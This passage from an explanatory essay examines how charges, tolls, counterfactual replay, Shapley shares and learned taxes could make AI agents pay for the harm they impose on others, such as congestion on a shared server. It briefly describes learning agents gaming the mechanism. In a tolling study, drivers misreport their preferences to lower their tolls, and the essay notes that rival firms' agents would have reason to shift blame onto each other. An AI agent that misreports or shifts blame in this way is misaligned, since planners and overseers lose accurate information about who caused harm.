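Advocates of charges answer that charges can avoid some of the problems with liability. The server's owner already counts batches to run the server. If the owner collects $3 before each batch, nobody has to trace the harm afterwards. A's lack of money doesn't matter either, because with $6 in its account, A can buy two batches but not a third.

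They also point out that Weitzman compared one fixed charge with one fixed cap, whereas a planner could use the rising schedule of $1, $3 and $5. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2002 that such a schedule beats a cap even when harm rises steeply, if the planner knows how harm varies with activity. A cap makes no use of what A knows about the value of its own queries. An agent trained to respect others must estimate B's losses without seeing B's accounts.

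Faivre and Cen also describe practical advantages of taxes. Firms already file tax returns and governments already audit them, whereas the expertise needed to test AI systems is scarce. Governments can tax a measurable activity without deciding what counts as a safe model. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax with a simple majority, while a minority in the Senate can block most regulation. Faivre and Cen nonetheless present taxes as a complement to other rules.

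Pricing works only for harm that closely follows from something countable, so liability or limits seem better suited to other harms. For example, if each message to a murder hotline carried a fee high enough to make a developer careful, every witness who had seen something would have to pay it too.

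## Can the harm be measured?

The server's owner can count A's batches, but B's loss is harder to establish. It is the difference between the delay B had and the delay B would have had without A, and the second delay can't be observed. Every scheme described so far except free bargaining needs an estimate of this counterfactual. A planner needs it to set a charge or a cap, a court needs it to award damages, and the formulas for pivot payments and difference rewards include it. In free bargaining, B still has to judge its own loss, but it doesn't have to convince anyone else.

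### What a wrong charge does

Any charge between $2 and $4 a batch leads to the best outcome on the server, but larger errors have very different effects.

| Charge per batch | Batches A runs | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| 1.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

A charge of $1.50 moves money from A to the planner and changes nothing else. At $5, A gives up its second and third batches. The second was worth $1 more than the harm it did, but giving up the third avoids enough harm that social welfare is still higher than with no charge. At $7, A stops altogether, which is worse than having no charge.

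Errors matter less when activity can vary smoothly. On the two roads described earlier, the correct toll cuts the total delay from 1 to 0.75. If the planner charges only half the marginal harm, two-thirds of the drivers stay on the first road and the total delay is about 0.78, so the toll still achieves eight-ninths of the possible reduction. Charging double the marginal harm gives the same total.

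Sharon, Boyles and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Marginal Cost Pricing with a Fixed Error Factor in Traffic Networks*, that if every toll is too low by the same factor, total travel time is never worse than with no tolls, and it never rises as the tolls get closer to the correct level. Tolls that are too high have no such guarantee. Suppose the travel time on one road equals the share of drivers using it, and a second road always takes 10. Without tolls, everybody uses the first road and takes 1, which is the best outcome. Only the first road has a toll, because extra drivers don't slow the second. A large enough multiple of the correct toll would push nearly everybody onto the second road.

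This favours starting with a low charge, but the proof requires the same error on every road. Sharon and colleagues also describe two identical roads between which traffic splits evenly. If the planner gets the toll wrong on only one, drivers shift to the cheaper one and the total travel time rises. Similarly, a planner who undercharges for one server and charges correctly for another could crowd agents onto the cheaper server.

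A charge can also go out of date. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) shows that tolls fixed for the expected traffic can increase the total cost if fewer drivers turn up. On a day when B is idle, A's third batch hurts nobody, but a fixed $3 charge still stops it and wastes $2. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) uses the size of the error in a toll to limit how large the resulting loss can be. The limit applies only if the social cost changes smoothly with traffic, so it doesn't cover a server that crashes at a certain load.

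### Rerunning events without one agent

The most direct way to find the counterfactual is to rerun events without one agent. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this with simulated self-driving cars that choose between routes. After a simulated day, they removed one car, kept every other car's route and the simulator's random seed the same, and ran the day again. They recorded how much each remaining driver's travel time changed. These changes filled one column of what they call the marginal cost matrix, and the column's total measures the missing car's effect on everybody else. They then put the car back and removed the next one.

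Each day therefore needs one extra simulation per car. If ten cars each choose between two routes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of choices, and training that visits all of them needs up to 10,240 extra simulations. With twenty cars, the maximum is about 21 million. These totals apply to training, in which agents try many combinations, whereas a planner who only wants to bill ten cars for what they did today needs ten extra simulations.

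Before using the totals in the matrix in a bill, a planner would have to recalculate them from the raw delays. Psarou and colleagues pass each change in travel time through a function that levels off at 1, to stop extreme values from disrupting training. As a result, a delay of 10 counts for hardly more than a delay of 2.

The simulator is the larger obstacle. It has to reproduce everything that affects the harm, and A's firm would have good reason to dispute it if a bill depended on the result.

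### Learning the counterfactual from experience

Without a simulator, a planner can try to predict the missing outcome from records of what agents did before. The best-known method is counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which trains a program called a critic to predict the team's future reward for any combination of actions. In the account that Castellini and colleagues give, the credit for agent i's action is

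Aᵢ = Q(a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(a₋ᵢ, b),

where Q(a) is the critic's prediction for the actions that the agents took. The sum covers every action b that i could have chosen while the others' actions, a₋ᵢ, stayed the same. It weights each action by πᵢ(b), the probability that i would choose it. An agent therefore gets credit for doing better than its own average.

Suppose A can run one, two or three batches on the server and chooses each equally often. The critic correctly predicts social welfare of 5 for one batch, 6 for two and 3 for three, an average of 4.67. A's credit is the predicted welfare for its choice minus this average, which is 1.33 for running two batches and −1.67 for running three.

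COMA needs no reruns, but its critic is difficult to train. The critic learns partly from its own earlier predictions, which keep changing, and the number of combinations of actions it has to cover grows exponentially with the number of agents. Castellini and colleagues avoid the first problem by training a program to predict only the immediate reward, which is an ordinary statistical fit to recorded outcomes. They then subtract the predicted reward for the agent's alternatives at each step and add up the differences, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially.

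Records also can't show what an untried action would have done. If A has run three batches every day, the server's logs don't show how long B would be delayed if A ran two. The owner could find out by limiting A to two batches on randomly chosen days, which would cost A $2 each time.

### A test on simulated wildfires

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares replay with a learned critic. Eight agents representing hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can save any moment and replay it with different actions but the same random events. The benchmark measures the damage each agent prevents, and the same calculation with the sign reversed gives the damage an agent causes.

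Moghaddasi computed an agent's replay reward by rerunning a single step without the water or firebreak that agent had placed and measuring the extra burning. Other agents' rewards came from the team's overall result, from a count of the cells they had treated on or beside the fire, or from a COMA-style critic's estimate. The burn score is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

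| Reward for each agent | Burn score on new fires |
|---|---|
| Burning it prevented, from replay | 20.9% |
| Cells it treated on or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| The whole team's result | 26.6% |
| Credit from a learned critic | 27.0% |

Moghaddasi trained the agents eight times with each reward, and replay beat all three alternatives in every matched pair of runs. The learned critic scored poorly, perhaps because half of its runs ended with agents that could no longer learn, but preventing this didn't make it any better than the team reward.

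The critics' predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the team's results, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than replay indicated. One action's effect is tiny compared with the whole fire, so a small error in the prediction for the fire can be a huge error in the credit for the action. In at least 19 of 64 cases for each critic, nothing the agent could do made any difference in any replay, yet the critic still gave the agent's actions credit or blame.

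Exaggerated figures matter less in training than in a bill. The learning algorithm rescales all the credit before using it, so multiplying every figure by nine would have no effect. A charge on the server of nine times the correct amount would be $27 a batch, so A would run nothing.

Replay works well only if chance events repeat exactly. Using an earlier version of the simulator's rules, Moghaddasi let the fire spread randomly in the rerun, and the variance of the credit rose 934-fold. Almost half of the estimates then implied that fighting the fire had made it worse, which the rules make impossible. Outside a simulator, chance events never repeat exactly, so a planner would have to average over many similar days.

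### When several agents cause the harm together

Removing one agent at a time can overstate or understate the total harm when the harm has joint causes. Suppose A and C each send one batch. The server can handle either batch alone, but the two together crash it, which costs B $10. Removing either agent would prevent the crash, so each has a marginal harm of $10, and the planner would bill them a total of $20 for a $10 loss. Now suppose either batch alone would crash the server. Removing just one agent would not prevent the crash, so each has a marginal harm of zero and neither pays anything for the $10 loss.

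The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a total among its joint causes. For N agents, agent i's share is

φᵢ = (1/N) Σ Mᵢ(k),

where k runs from 1 to N and Mᵢ(k) is the average harm that i adds across all groups of k agents that include it. If the crash takes both batches, A adds nothing on its own and $10 when C is present, so its share is $5. If either batch is enough, A adds $10 on its own and nothing when C is present, and its share is again $5. The shares always add up to the total harm.

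An equal split can give agents the wrong incentive, although it may seem fairer. Suppose it takes both batches to crash the server and each batch is worth $7. Social welfare is highest, at $7, when only one agent runs. If each agent's share is $5, both run and welfare falls to $4, whereas a marginal charge of $10 would make one of them stop. The equal split, which is the Shapley value here, works better when either batch alone would crash the server and each is worth $3. Neither agent should run, but both do under a marginal charge, which is zero here, whereas a $5 share would stop them.

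An exact calculation also requires the harm from every possible group, which means 1,024 groups for ten agents and over a million for twenty. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reduces the work by sampling groups at random. It uses a learned critic to value each group, replacing the actions of absent agents with a default action, so errors in the critic's estimates lead to errors in the shares. Agents trained this way outperformed those trained by earlier methods in simulated StarCraft II battles, which suggests that the shares were useful for training but doesn't show that they were accurate.

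### Removing a member of a language-model team

Teams of language models should be easier to rerun than traffic, because a developer can save the text that the models exchange. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, has the Solver also answer without the Thinker's text and rewards the Thinker for the difference in score, so the Thinker gets no credit for a problem that the Solver would have solved anyway.

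On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than a shared reward for all four models in the main comparison. Results on other tests were mixed. For one model, accuracy on a set of old competition questions fell from 57.5% to 45%, while for another it rose from 25% to 35%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. CCPO also requires more computation than the shared reward for the same number of training problems.

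The method has no matching counterfactual for the Solver, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

Rewards based on removing agents did worse than a shared reward in a hospital application. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) built a team of four agents to write reports on chest X-rays. Three agents examine the left, right and centre of the image, and the fourth combines their notes into a report. To measure a regional agent's contribution, the researchers removed its notes, had the fourth agent rewrite the report and compared the scores. Training each regional agent on this difference gave worse results than the shared reward on every measure in both datasets. On the larger dataset, a score for identifying diseases correctly was 0.518 with the individual rewards and 0.556 with the shared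 reward.

Baba and colleagues suggest that the rerun was unrealistic. In normal use, the fourth agent always receives three sets of notes. When one set is missing, the score depends partly on how well the agent handles an input it would never otherwise see, so the difference in scores doesn't isolate the value of the missing notes.

A more realistic default might replace the missing notes with a routine description of a healthy lung. But the default also determines how much an agent pays. With a default of one batch, A would pay $3 instead of $4 for running two batches. COMA avoids choosing a default by comparing an agent with its own average behaviour. Castellini and colleagues prove that subtracting such an average doesn't bias training, but the average would be a poor basis for charging agents. If A ran three batches every day, its average would be three, and it would pay nothing.

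### Finding the agent at fault

When a large team of agents fails, developers often ask only which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Another language model usually has to work this out from the log, and the latest results show that this is difficult. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the log entries that contributed to the final result before asking a model to judge them. On Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs, this method with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the right agent in 69.6% of cases and the exact step in 46.2%. The judge was also given the correct answer to each task, which developers often wouldn't have in practice.

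Accuracy is lower on long logs. Luo and colleagues also tested nine methods with two cheaper models on 1,140 runs that averaged 156 steps. No method identified the right agent in more than about 54% of cases or the exact step in more than 24%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six frontier models, and the highest accuracy at finding the exact step fell from 63.2% on short scientific tasks to 26.8% on long software tasks. The models were better at recognising that a run had failed than at finding where it had failed.

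To test these methods, researchers need failures with a known cause, which they can create by inserting errors into successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro benchmark contains 12,326 failures made this way, each checked to confirm that the error changed the outcome. But the inserted errors may be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, for two kinds of agent, a simple program that read one step at a time could pick out the faulty step in 95–100% of runs from its wording, without following how the error led to the failure. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on real accidents.

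If investigators identify the right agent 70% of the time and bill it for the full harm, an agent that does $10 of harm expects to pay $7, which may still be enough to make it more careful. But in the other 30% of cases, an innocent agent gets the bill. A multiplier like the one for untraced harm would correct the guilty agent's expected payment, but innocent agents would also pay more.

Rerunning a failure would be stronger evidence of its cause than a model's assessment of the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes reruns as the standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused its failure. Investigators would remove the suspected cause, restart the agent from a saved state, usually several times, and see what happens. The paper warns that exact replay may be unavailable for models that run on a provider's servers.

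*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that follows a similar procedure. Where possible, its operators replay a failure while changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. If this doesn't isolate the cause, they record the failure as "multi-cause or unknown". An engineer can leave a case in that category, but the victim bears the loss unless someone else pays for it.

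Agents could also judge one another. In *POIROT* (2026), members of a simulated trading team voted on which of them had caused a failure. They were right in 48% to 67% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 33% to 54% for a single model. Unlike these teammates, agents belonging to rival firms would have a reason to blame each other if the verdict decided who paid.

### Asking those who suffer the harm

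B usually knows more about its own losses than any outside investigator. Pivot payments give B a reason to report its losses honestly, but only by charging B as well.

The economist Hal Varian proposed another solution in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (1994). In his compensation mechanism, A and B each announce a price per batch, and A then decides how many batches to run. For each batch, A pays the price B announced, and B receives the price A announced. A also pays a penalty if the two prices differ.

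Suppose both announce $3.50. A runs two batches and pays $7, which leaves it with $3. B receives $7, loses $4 to delays and also ends with $3. If B exaggerates and announces $5, A cuts back to one batch. B receives $3.50 and loses $1, so it ends with $2.50. If B announces $1.50 to encourage more batches, A runs three, and B receives $10.50, loses $9 and ends with $1.50. B therefore does best by leaving its price at $3.50. A can't lower its bill by announcing a lower price, because it pays B's price, and a mismatch would only bring a penalty.

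Batches can't be split, so any matching price from $3 to $4 would work. The planner doesn't need to know either side's figures, and the payments balance when the prices match.

However, A and B must know each other's gains and losses to work out these prices. That might be realistic for two firms that have shared a server for years, but not for agents that meet once. The mechanism also needs somebody to represent the victims, so it helps the users of the public website in the earlier example only if they have a representative.

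### Delayed harm and harm without a price

Some harm appears only long after the act. If a research agent uses up its team's monthly search allowance in the first week, a measurement taken that day shows no loss. Moghaddasi's training reward has the same weakness because it covers a single step, so an agent gets no reward when it builds a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later. On one fire that Moghaddasi examined closely, ground crews trained this way tended to spray water directly on the flames, which is rewarded immediately.

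Replaying events to the end would capture the delayed effects, but it would also add more random variation. Moghaddasi replayed alternative actions up to 256 times each for one critic and still couldn't reliably rank them. A planner might do better by estimating the value of the remaining stock and charging agents for each unit as they use it, as a utility might charge more for water during a drought.

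A planner may also measure an effect accurately without knowing what it is worth. Sharon and colleagues point out that tolls based on hours of delay will all be wrong by the same factor if the planner misjudges the value of an hour. Firms can at least say what a delayed job costs them. It is much harder to put a value on the leak of a medical record or the distress that a false murder tip could cause the victim's family.

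Governments put prices on some harms that nobody trades. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. Where no accepted figure exists, economists sometimes ask people what they would pay to avoid the harm. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, economists used such a survey to estimate the loss to Americans, most of whom would never visit the area, at $2.8 billion.

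The answers can be nearly useless, however. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A charge based on those figures would be nearly the same for a small spill as for one that killed a hundred times as many birds.

### Where measurement works now

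Harm is easiest to measure when it comes from congestion on a single shared resource. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) studies problems in which the total benefit from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. If f(x) is the benefit with x users, the effect of one user is f(x) − f(x − 1), which can be calculated without rerunning the system with that user removed. The calculation takes the same effort for ten agents as for a thousand. In one of the paper's examples, visitors to a section of beach get a total benefit of x·e^(−x/6), which is highest with six visitors. The total is 2.01 with nine visitors and 1.89 with ten, so the tenth visitor lowers it by 0.12.

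A server's owner could build a similar formula for delay by recording response times at different loads. The owner would still have to ask customers what a second of delay costs them, but a rough answer may be good enough.

The owner could also adjust the charge by trial and error. Sharon and colleagues prove that, as tolls rise, total travel time falls to a single minimum and then rises, so a planner can keep raising tolls until travel time stops falling. This works on roads because everybody still makes the trip. On a server, delays are lowest when A runs nothing, so the owner would have to count the value of the batches that A gave up as well as the delays.

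The harm can also be measured when one company owns all the agents and can save and replay their work. CCPO's reruns are practical because each one needs only another answer from the Solver. If an agent fills a shared database, the company can make the same comparison by running the other agents' searches with and without that agent's entries. When agents belong to different firms, an investigator would need access to each firm's models and records to make the comparison.

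None of these methods is ready to measure harm that spreads through people's decisions. To charge a seller's agent for fake reviews, a planner would have to estimate what thousands of shoppers would have bought if they had read honest ones.

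## Do learning agents behave better when charged?

A charge of $3 a batch should make A drop its third batch, which is worth only $2. This assumes that whoever decides how many batches to run also cares about the bill. In most experiments with learning agents, the researchers guarantee this by subtracting the charge from the reward the agent learns to maximise. Outside the laboratory, the bill goes to the agent's principal, and the agent's behaviour stays the same unless the principal changes it.

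### From the bill to the agent

Suppose A's agent always runs three batches a day, and the server's owner starts charging $3 for each. A's firm now keeps 12 − 9 = $3 a day. If the agent stopped at two batches, the firm would keep 10 − 6 = $4. Fixing the agent would raise social welfare by $3 a day but earn the firm only $1. If an engineer charged $700 for the work, the firm would take almost two years to recover the money.

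The rising schedule of $1, $3 and $5 works better than a flat charge. The firm keeps $3 with three batches and $6 with two, so it gains $3 from fixing the agent, the same as society does. A flat charge can be high enough to stop a firm that can adjust for free, but too low to make a costly adjustment worthwhile.

Many firms rent their agents from a developer and so can't retrain them, though they can rewrite the agents' instructions, cap their spending or switch to a rival product. Experiments that change a reward during training therefore show whether a charge would steer an agent that took it into account, but not whether firms would make their agents do so.

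### Routers and drivers

Wolpert and Tumer replaced their routers' goals altogether, an approach they describe as including tolls as a special case. They compared selfish routers with learning routers. The selfish routers sent traffic along the path with the lowest cost for that traffic, using accurate figures for the load on every router a moment earlier. The learning routers learned from experience to maximise an approximate difference reward. The gap was widest on a small network with a newly added link and light traffic, where the average cost per packet was 8.35 with selfish routers, 41% higher than the 5.93 with learning routers. Before the link was added, the cost was 6.35 with either kind, so the link raised the cost with selfish routers and lowered it slightly with learning routers. Wolpert and Tumer give 32% as the largest gap, but that figure matches their result for slightly heavier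 traffic on the same network.

However, a calculation that used full knowledge of the loads made about half of the learning routers' decisions in these tests. Without that calculation, they did about as well as selfish routers on one network and worse on a larger one with more routes to choose from. The reward favored the right choices, but a simple learning method couldn't always find them.

Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, came closer to the position of an owner who has to pay. Each of their simulated drivers puts a weight of η on money and 1 − η on time, and learns by trial and error which route costs it least. If f is the travel time on a road and m is the marginal harm, the planner charges the driver

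(m + ηf) / η.

The driver then perceives a cost of (1 − η)f + (m + ηf), which is f + m. Every driver therefore gives equal weight to its own delay and the harm to others, however much it cares about money.

This toll depends on what drivers report about themselves, and a driver can lower it by claiming a higher η. Suppose f is 20, m is 10 and the driver's true η is 0.5. If the driver reports 0.5, it pays a toll of 40 and perceives a cost of 30. If it claims 0.8, the toll falls to 32.5 and the perceived cost to 26.25.

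To discourage this, the planner compares drivers' choices with their claims every 100 rounds. A driver that exaggerates its interest in money will keep choosing faster, more expensive routes than its claim implies. If it does so more often than ordinary experimentation would explain, the planner adds a penalty equal to the marginal harm of all its trips in that period. In the example, the penalty is 10 per trip, while the lie saves only 3.75.

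Ramos and colleagues tested the scheme on networks with between 1,700 and 360,600 drivers. When drivers were honest and the planner kept the toll revenue, average travel time was about 0.2% above the best possible. In a separate test, unpunished misreporting raised the excess only slightly, from 0.5% to between 0.7% and 0.9%, and penalties brought it back to 0.5%. But each driver's learning program counted every toll automatically, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real owner would pass the toll on to its agent.

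Charging drivers different amounts for the same road may also strike them as unfair. Rosseau, Turrini and colleagues, in *Scaling Marginal Cost Tolling to Address Heterogeneity under Imperfect Information*, instead charge everyone the marginal harm multiplied by the same factor. Their simulated drivers kept switching to whichever route was cheapest for them, and a wide range of factors reduced total travel time, including some that produced small tolls. However, they also show that a badly chosen factor can do unlimited damage, and they cite a proof that any toll rule that ignores a network's layout and improves some networks must make another one worse. The only exception is networks whose roads all run in parallel.

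### Payments that agents and planners learn to set

The tolls so far came from a formula. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) had each agent learn what to pay the others. Its method, LIO, estimates how a payment would change another agent's next learning step and how that change would affect the payer. The payer then adjusts its payments to increase its own reward minus what it pays out.

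"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" tests its method, LIO, in Escape Room, a small social dilemma game designed for the paper. An agent that opens a door earns 10, but only if enough others are pulling a lever. Any other change of position carries a penalty of 1. Selfish agents learn to stay where they are or to wait at the door for another agent to pull the lever. With LIO, the agents learned to reward those who pulled it, and their total reward came close to the maximum.

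LIO adds each payment directly to the recipient's training reward. The payer also has to know or estimate how the recipient learns, which a firm would be unlikely to want to reveal to a rival.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used a learning planner to set income taxes for simulated workers who gather materials, trade them and build houses. An early version of the work reported a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than under a standard tax formula. The experiment showed that a planner could learn useful rates while the taxpayers were still learning how to respond, although these taxes redistribute income rather than correct an externality.

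*AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to the depletion of a shared resource. A planner learns to set prices in a market where learning agents draw on the resource. When the resource was scarce, the planner's prices preserved it much better than ordinary market prices did. The agents faced these prices as part of the market, which is more realistic than having a researcher write a deduction into each agent's reward, but they were still built to respond to prices.

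### Vehicles that count the delays they cause

Psarou and colleagues measure harm by removing one self-driving car at a time. They also tested what happens when the cars learn from that measurement. They started with 22 simulated human drivers and two routes. After 200 days, ten of the drivers switched to self-driving cars, which had to learn their routes again. Selfish cars learned only from their own travel time, while harm-aware cars also lost reward for delaying others. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training, for the version that counts delays to human drivers as well as to other self-driving cars. UCB is a simple method for choosing among a few options, while MAPPO and IDQN train neural networks.

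| Learning method | Selfish cars | Humans alongside selfish cars | Harm-aware cars | Humans alongside harm-aware cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

Both groups arrived sooner with every method. The results were similar when the researchers added random variation to the traffic.

These gains came from faster learning. The cars had no conflict of interest to resolve, because the network's only selfish equilibrium puts them all on the same route, which also gives the lowest total travel time. The selfish cars did badly because they hadn't yet learned what was best for themselves. The experiment is useful evidence that information about harm can speed up learning, but it doesn't show that a charge can restrain agents that would profit from doing harm.

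The weight on harm was also far from Pigou's. The researchers compressed each delay to a value of at most 1, then multiplied it by 200. A car could therefore lose almost 200 points for delaying one other driver by several seconds, but only one point for a second of its own time. A charge that high would be hard to defend as compensation for a few seconds of delay.

In a second test, on the road network of the French town of Saint-Arnoult, selfish choices did fall short of the best possible outcome. With a weight of 0.3, the benefit almost disappeared. Total travel time for all 111 travellers fell by 5 seconds, from 27,494 to 27,489, which is less than the variation between runs with selfish cars. Six of the ten self-driving cars saved time, one of them by 0.03 seconds. Together the ten saved about 7.2 seconds, and a single car accounted for 7.1 of those. When the cars counted only delays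 to one another, total travel time rose by about a second.

### A planner that learns a corrective tax

*LOPT*, short for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is the most direct attempt to build Pigou's tax into multiagent learning. It trains a planner alongside the agents and changes the reward each agent learns from.

At every step the planner sees the whole environment, including what each agent did and earned. It then chooses a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance rate δᵢ for each agent i. If rᵢ is the agent's reward, the planner changes it by

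Fᵢ = −θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σ θⱼrⱼ,

where the sum runs over all agents and gives the total tax revenue. Suppose one agent collects ten apples while another cleans up waste and earns nothing. If the planner taxes the first at 60% and gives all the revenue to the second, they end up with 4 and 6. The planner can also save revenue for later, so it can reward cleaning at a moment when nobody is collecting apples.

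The planner's reward is the sum of the agents' rewards before tax, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances differ too much. It learns by trial and error which rates raise that sum, while the agents learn from their rewards after tax.

#### What the tax is supposed to equal

Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the fall in social welfare when that agent departs from the best joint plan while all the others follow the plan. On the server, the best plan is two batches, with a welfare of 6. If A runs three, welfare falls to 3, so the externality is 3.

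Two of the paper's equations add this amount to the agent's reward. A would then get 10 for two batches and 12 + 3 = 15 for three, so it would be rewarded for the harm. The sign must be a mistake, because the paper reports that its tax makes cooperation each player's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. That couldn't happen if players, who already gain by defecting, also received a bonus for it. The proofs in the appendix also treat the externality as something to tax.

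Subtracting the amount fixes the example, because A now gets 10 for two batches and 9 for three. But the formula still charges less than Pigou's rule, because the fall in social welfare is the harm to others minus the agent's own gain. Suppose the third batch were worth $3 to A instead of $2. It would still cost B $5, so A shouldn't run it. But welfare would fall by only $2, so A would get 13 − 2 = 11 by running it, compared with 10 by stopping at two. In this kind of case, the formula deters a harmful action only if the agent gains less than half of what the others lose. A charge equal to B's loss would deter A from running the third batch whether it was worth $2 or $3 to A.

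This weakness affects the theory more than the experiments, because the planner learns whatever tax rates produce a high total rather than calculating them from the formula.

#### The two theorems

The first theorem proves that suitable rates exist for any agent at any step, provided that the other agents' actions count as a fixed part of its environment. The proof mostly consists of dividing the charge by the agent's earnings. To take $3 from an agent that earned $12, the planner sets a tax rate of 25% and no allowance. This works only if the agent earned something at that step, so an agent that does damage now and profits a week later would pay no tax until then. If an action earns little and does a lot of harm, the rate may also have to exceed 100%, but the planner in the experiments can't set one that high.

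By the second theorem, a planner that maximises social welfare will set rates "qualitatively equivalent" to the intended tax, if one ignores how the agents influence one another. If the rates weren't equivalent, some agent would prefer an action outside the best plan, and the planner could raise welfare by changing the rates.

Both conditions leave out the main difficulty, which is that the agents keep reacting to one another as they learn. "Qualitatively equivalent" is also a weak result, because it means only that the tax leads the agents to the same actions, and many different taxes can do that. Any charge between $2 and $4 makes A stop at two batches, so a planner that learned to charge $3.90 would have no reason to change it. Hua and colleagues present LOPT as a way to quantify externalities, but a tax that produces good behaviour needn't measure harm accurately, and an owner could fairly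 challenge the bill on that ground.

#### Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room with two agents, the best total is 9, because one agent loses 1 at the lever and the other earns 10 at the door. With three agents, two of which have to pull the lever, the best total is 8. LOPT reached the best total in both versions, and its agents escaped in a single step. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed completely. LIO came close to the best total but kept fluctuating. However, LOPT's agents had a learning rate ten times higher than LIO's, so the tax may not explain all of the difference in speed.

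The other test was Cleanup, in which agents earn 1 for each apple they collect. Waste accumulates and slows the growth of apples until an agent removes it, but removing it earns nothing. With two agents on a 7-by-7 map, LOPT came close to the best total, but so did several methods without a tax, including standard ones that train each agent only on its own reward. That map was evidently too easy to show whether agents need a tax.

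LIO did poorly on the two-agent maps once the agents could turn around, which they could not do in its original tests. In a harder version, five agents shared an 18-by-25 map for 1,000 steps, and LOPT did better than the three other methods it was compared with. In one game, one agent cleaned full-time, two collected apples full-time and two did some of each. The planner taxed the collectors heavily and paid the largest allowance to the cleaner.

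The planner in Escape Room likewise taxes the agent that opens the door and rewards those at the lever. Opening the door harms nobody, though Hua and colleagues interpret this as a tax on harm. The tax funds the reward for the agents at the lever, whose help to the others would otherwise go unrewarded. Both games therefore test mainly whether a planner can learn to subsidise help. Such subsidies are half of what Pigou proposed, but the results are only indirect evidence about charging an agent that slows down somebody else's server.

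### Tolls with only a few agents

The standard proof that tolls work assumes each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. A server may have only two or three large customers, and then the same toll can make the worst outcome worse.

Suppose A and B each have a job that can take a short route through one server or a long route through three. A's short route uses server 1, and its long route uses servers 2, 3 and 4. B's short route uses server 2, and its long route uses servers 1, 5 and 6. A server takes one minute to handle a job alone and delays each job by two minutes if it handles both. On each server, a job's toll equals the delay it causes the other job, which is one minute if they share the server and zero otherwise.

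| Routes | A's delay | A's toll | B's delay | B's toll | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both long | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A short, B long | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose both start on their long routes. Without tolls, A would switch to its short route and cut its delay from 3 to 2. B would then switch as well, and the total delay would fall to 2. With tolls, A's delay plus toll after switching would be 2 + 1 = 3, the same as before, so A has no reason to switch, and neither does B. If servers 3 to 6 were slightly faster, both would strictly prefer to stay.

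The toll is correct for A's switch alone, because the minute A saves is a minute B loses. The total improves only if both switch. Both taking the short routes is still an equilibrium under the toll, but the toll has added a second one with three times the delay.

Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) show in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* that if each road's delay rises in a straight line with traffic, the worst equilibrium without tolls can have 2.5 times the total delay of the best outcome. Tolls equal to marginal harm raise that limit to 3. If delay can rise with the square of traffic, these tolls raise the limit from 9.58 to 13. The same limits apply to coarse correlated equilibria, a wider class of outcomes that many simple learning methods reach on average, so learning agents are not automatically protected.

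Paccagnan and colleagues designed different tolls that lower the limits to about 2.01 and 5.10. These tolls depend only on how each road's delay varies with its traffic. Even tolls that stay constant as traffic changes lower the limits to about 2.15 and 5.33, which supports the earlier suggestion of a constant charge when agents might settle on a bad equilibrium.

These figures describe the worst case over all possible networks, and typical results may be much better. Paccagnan and colleagues also cite a proof that, on a fixed network, the outcome under tolls equal to marginal harm approaches the best possible as the number of users grows. The problem is more serious for a server with a few big customers than for a city's roads.

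### Charges that arrive late

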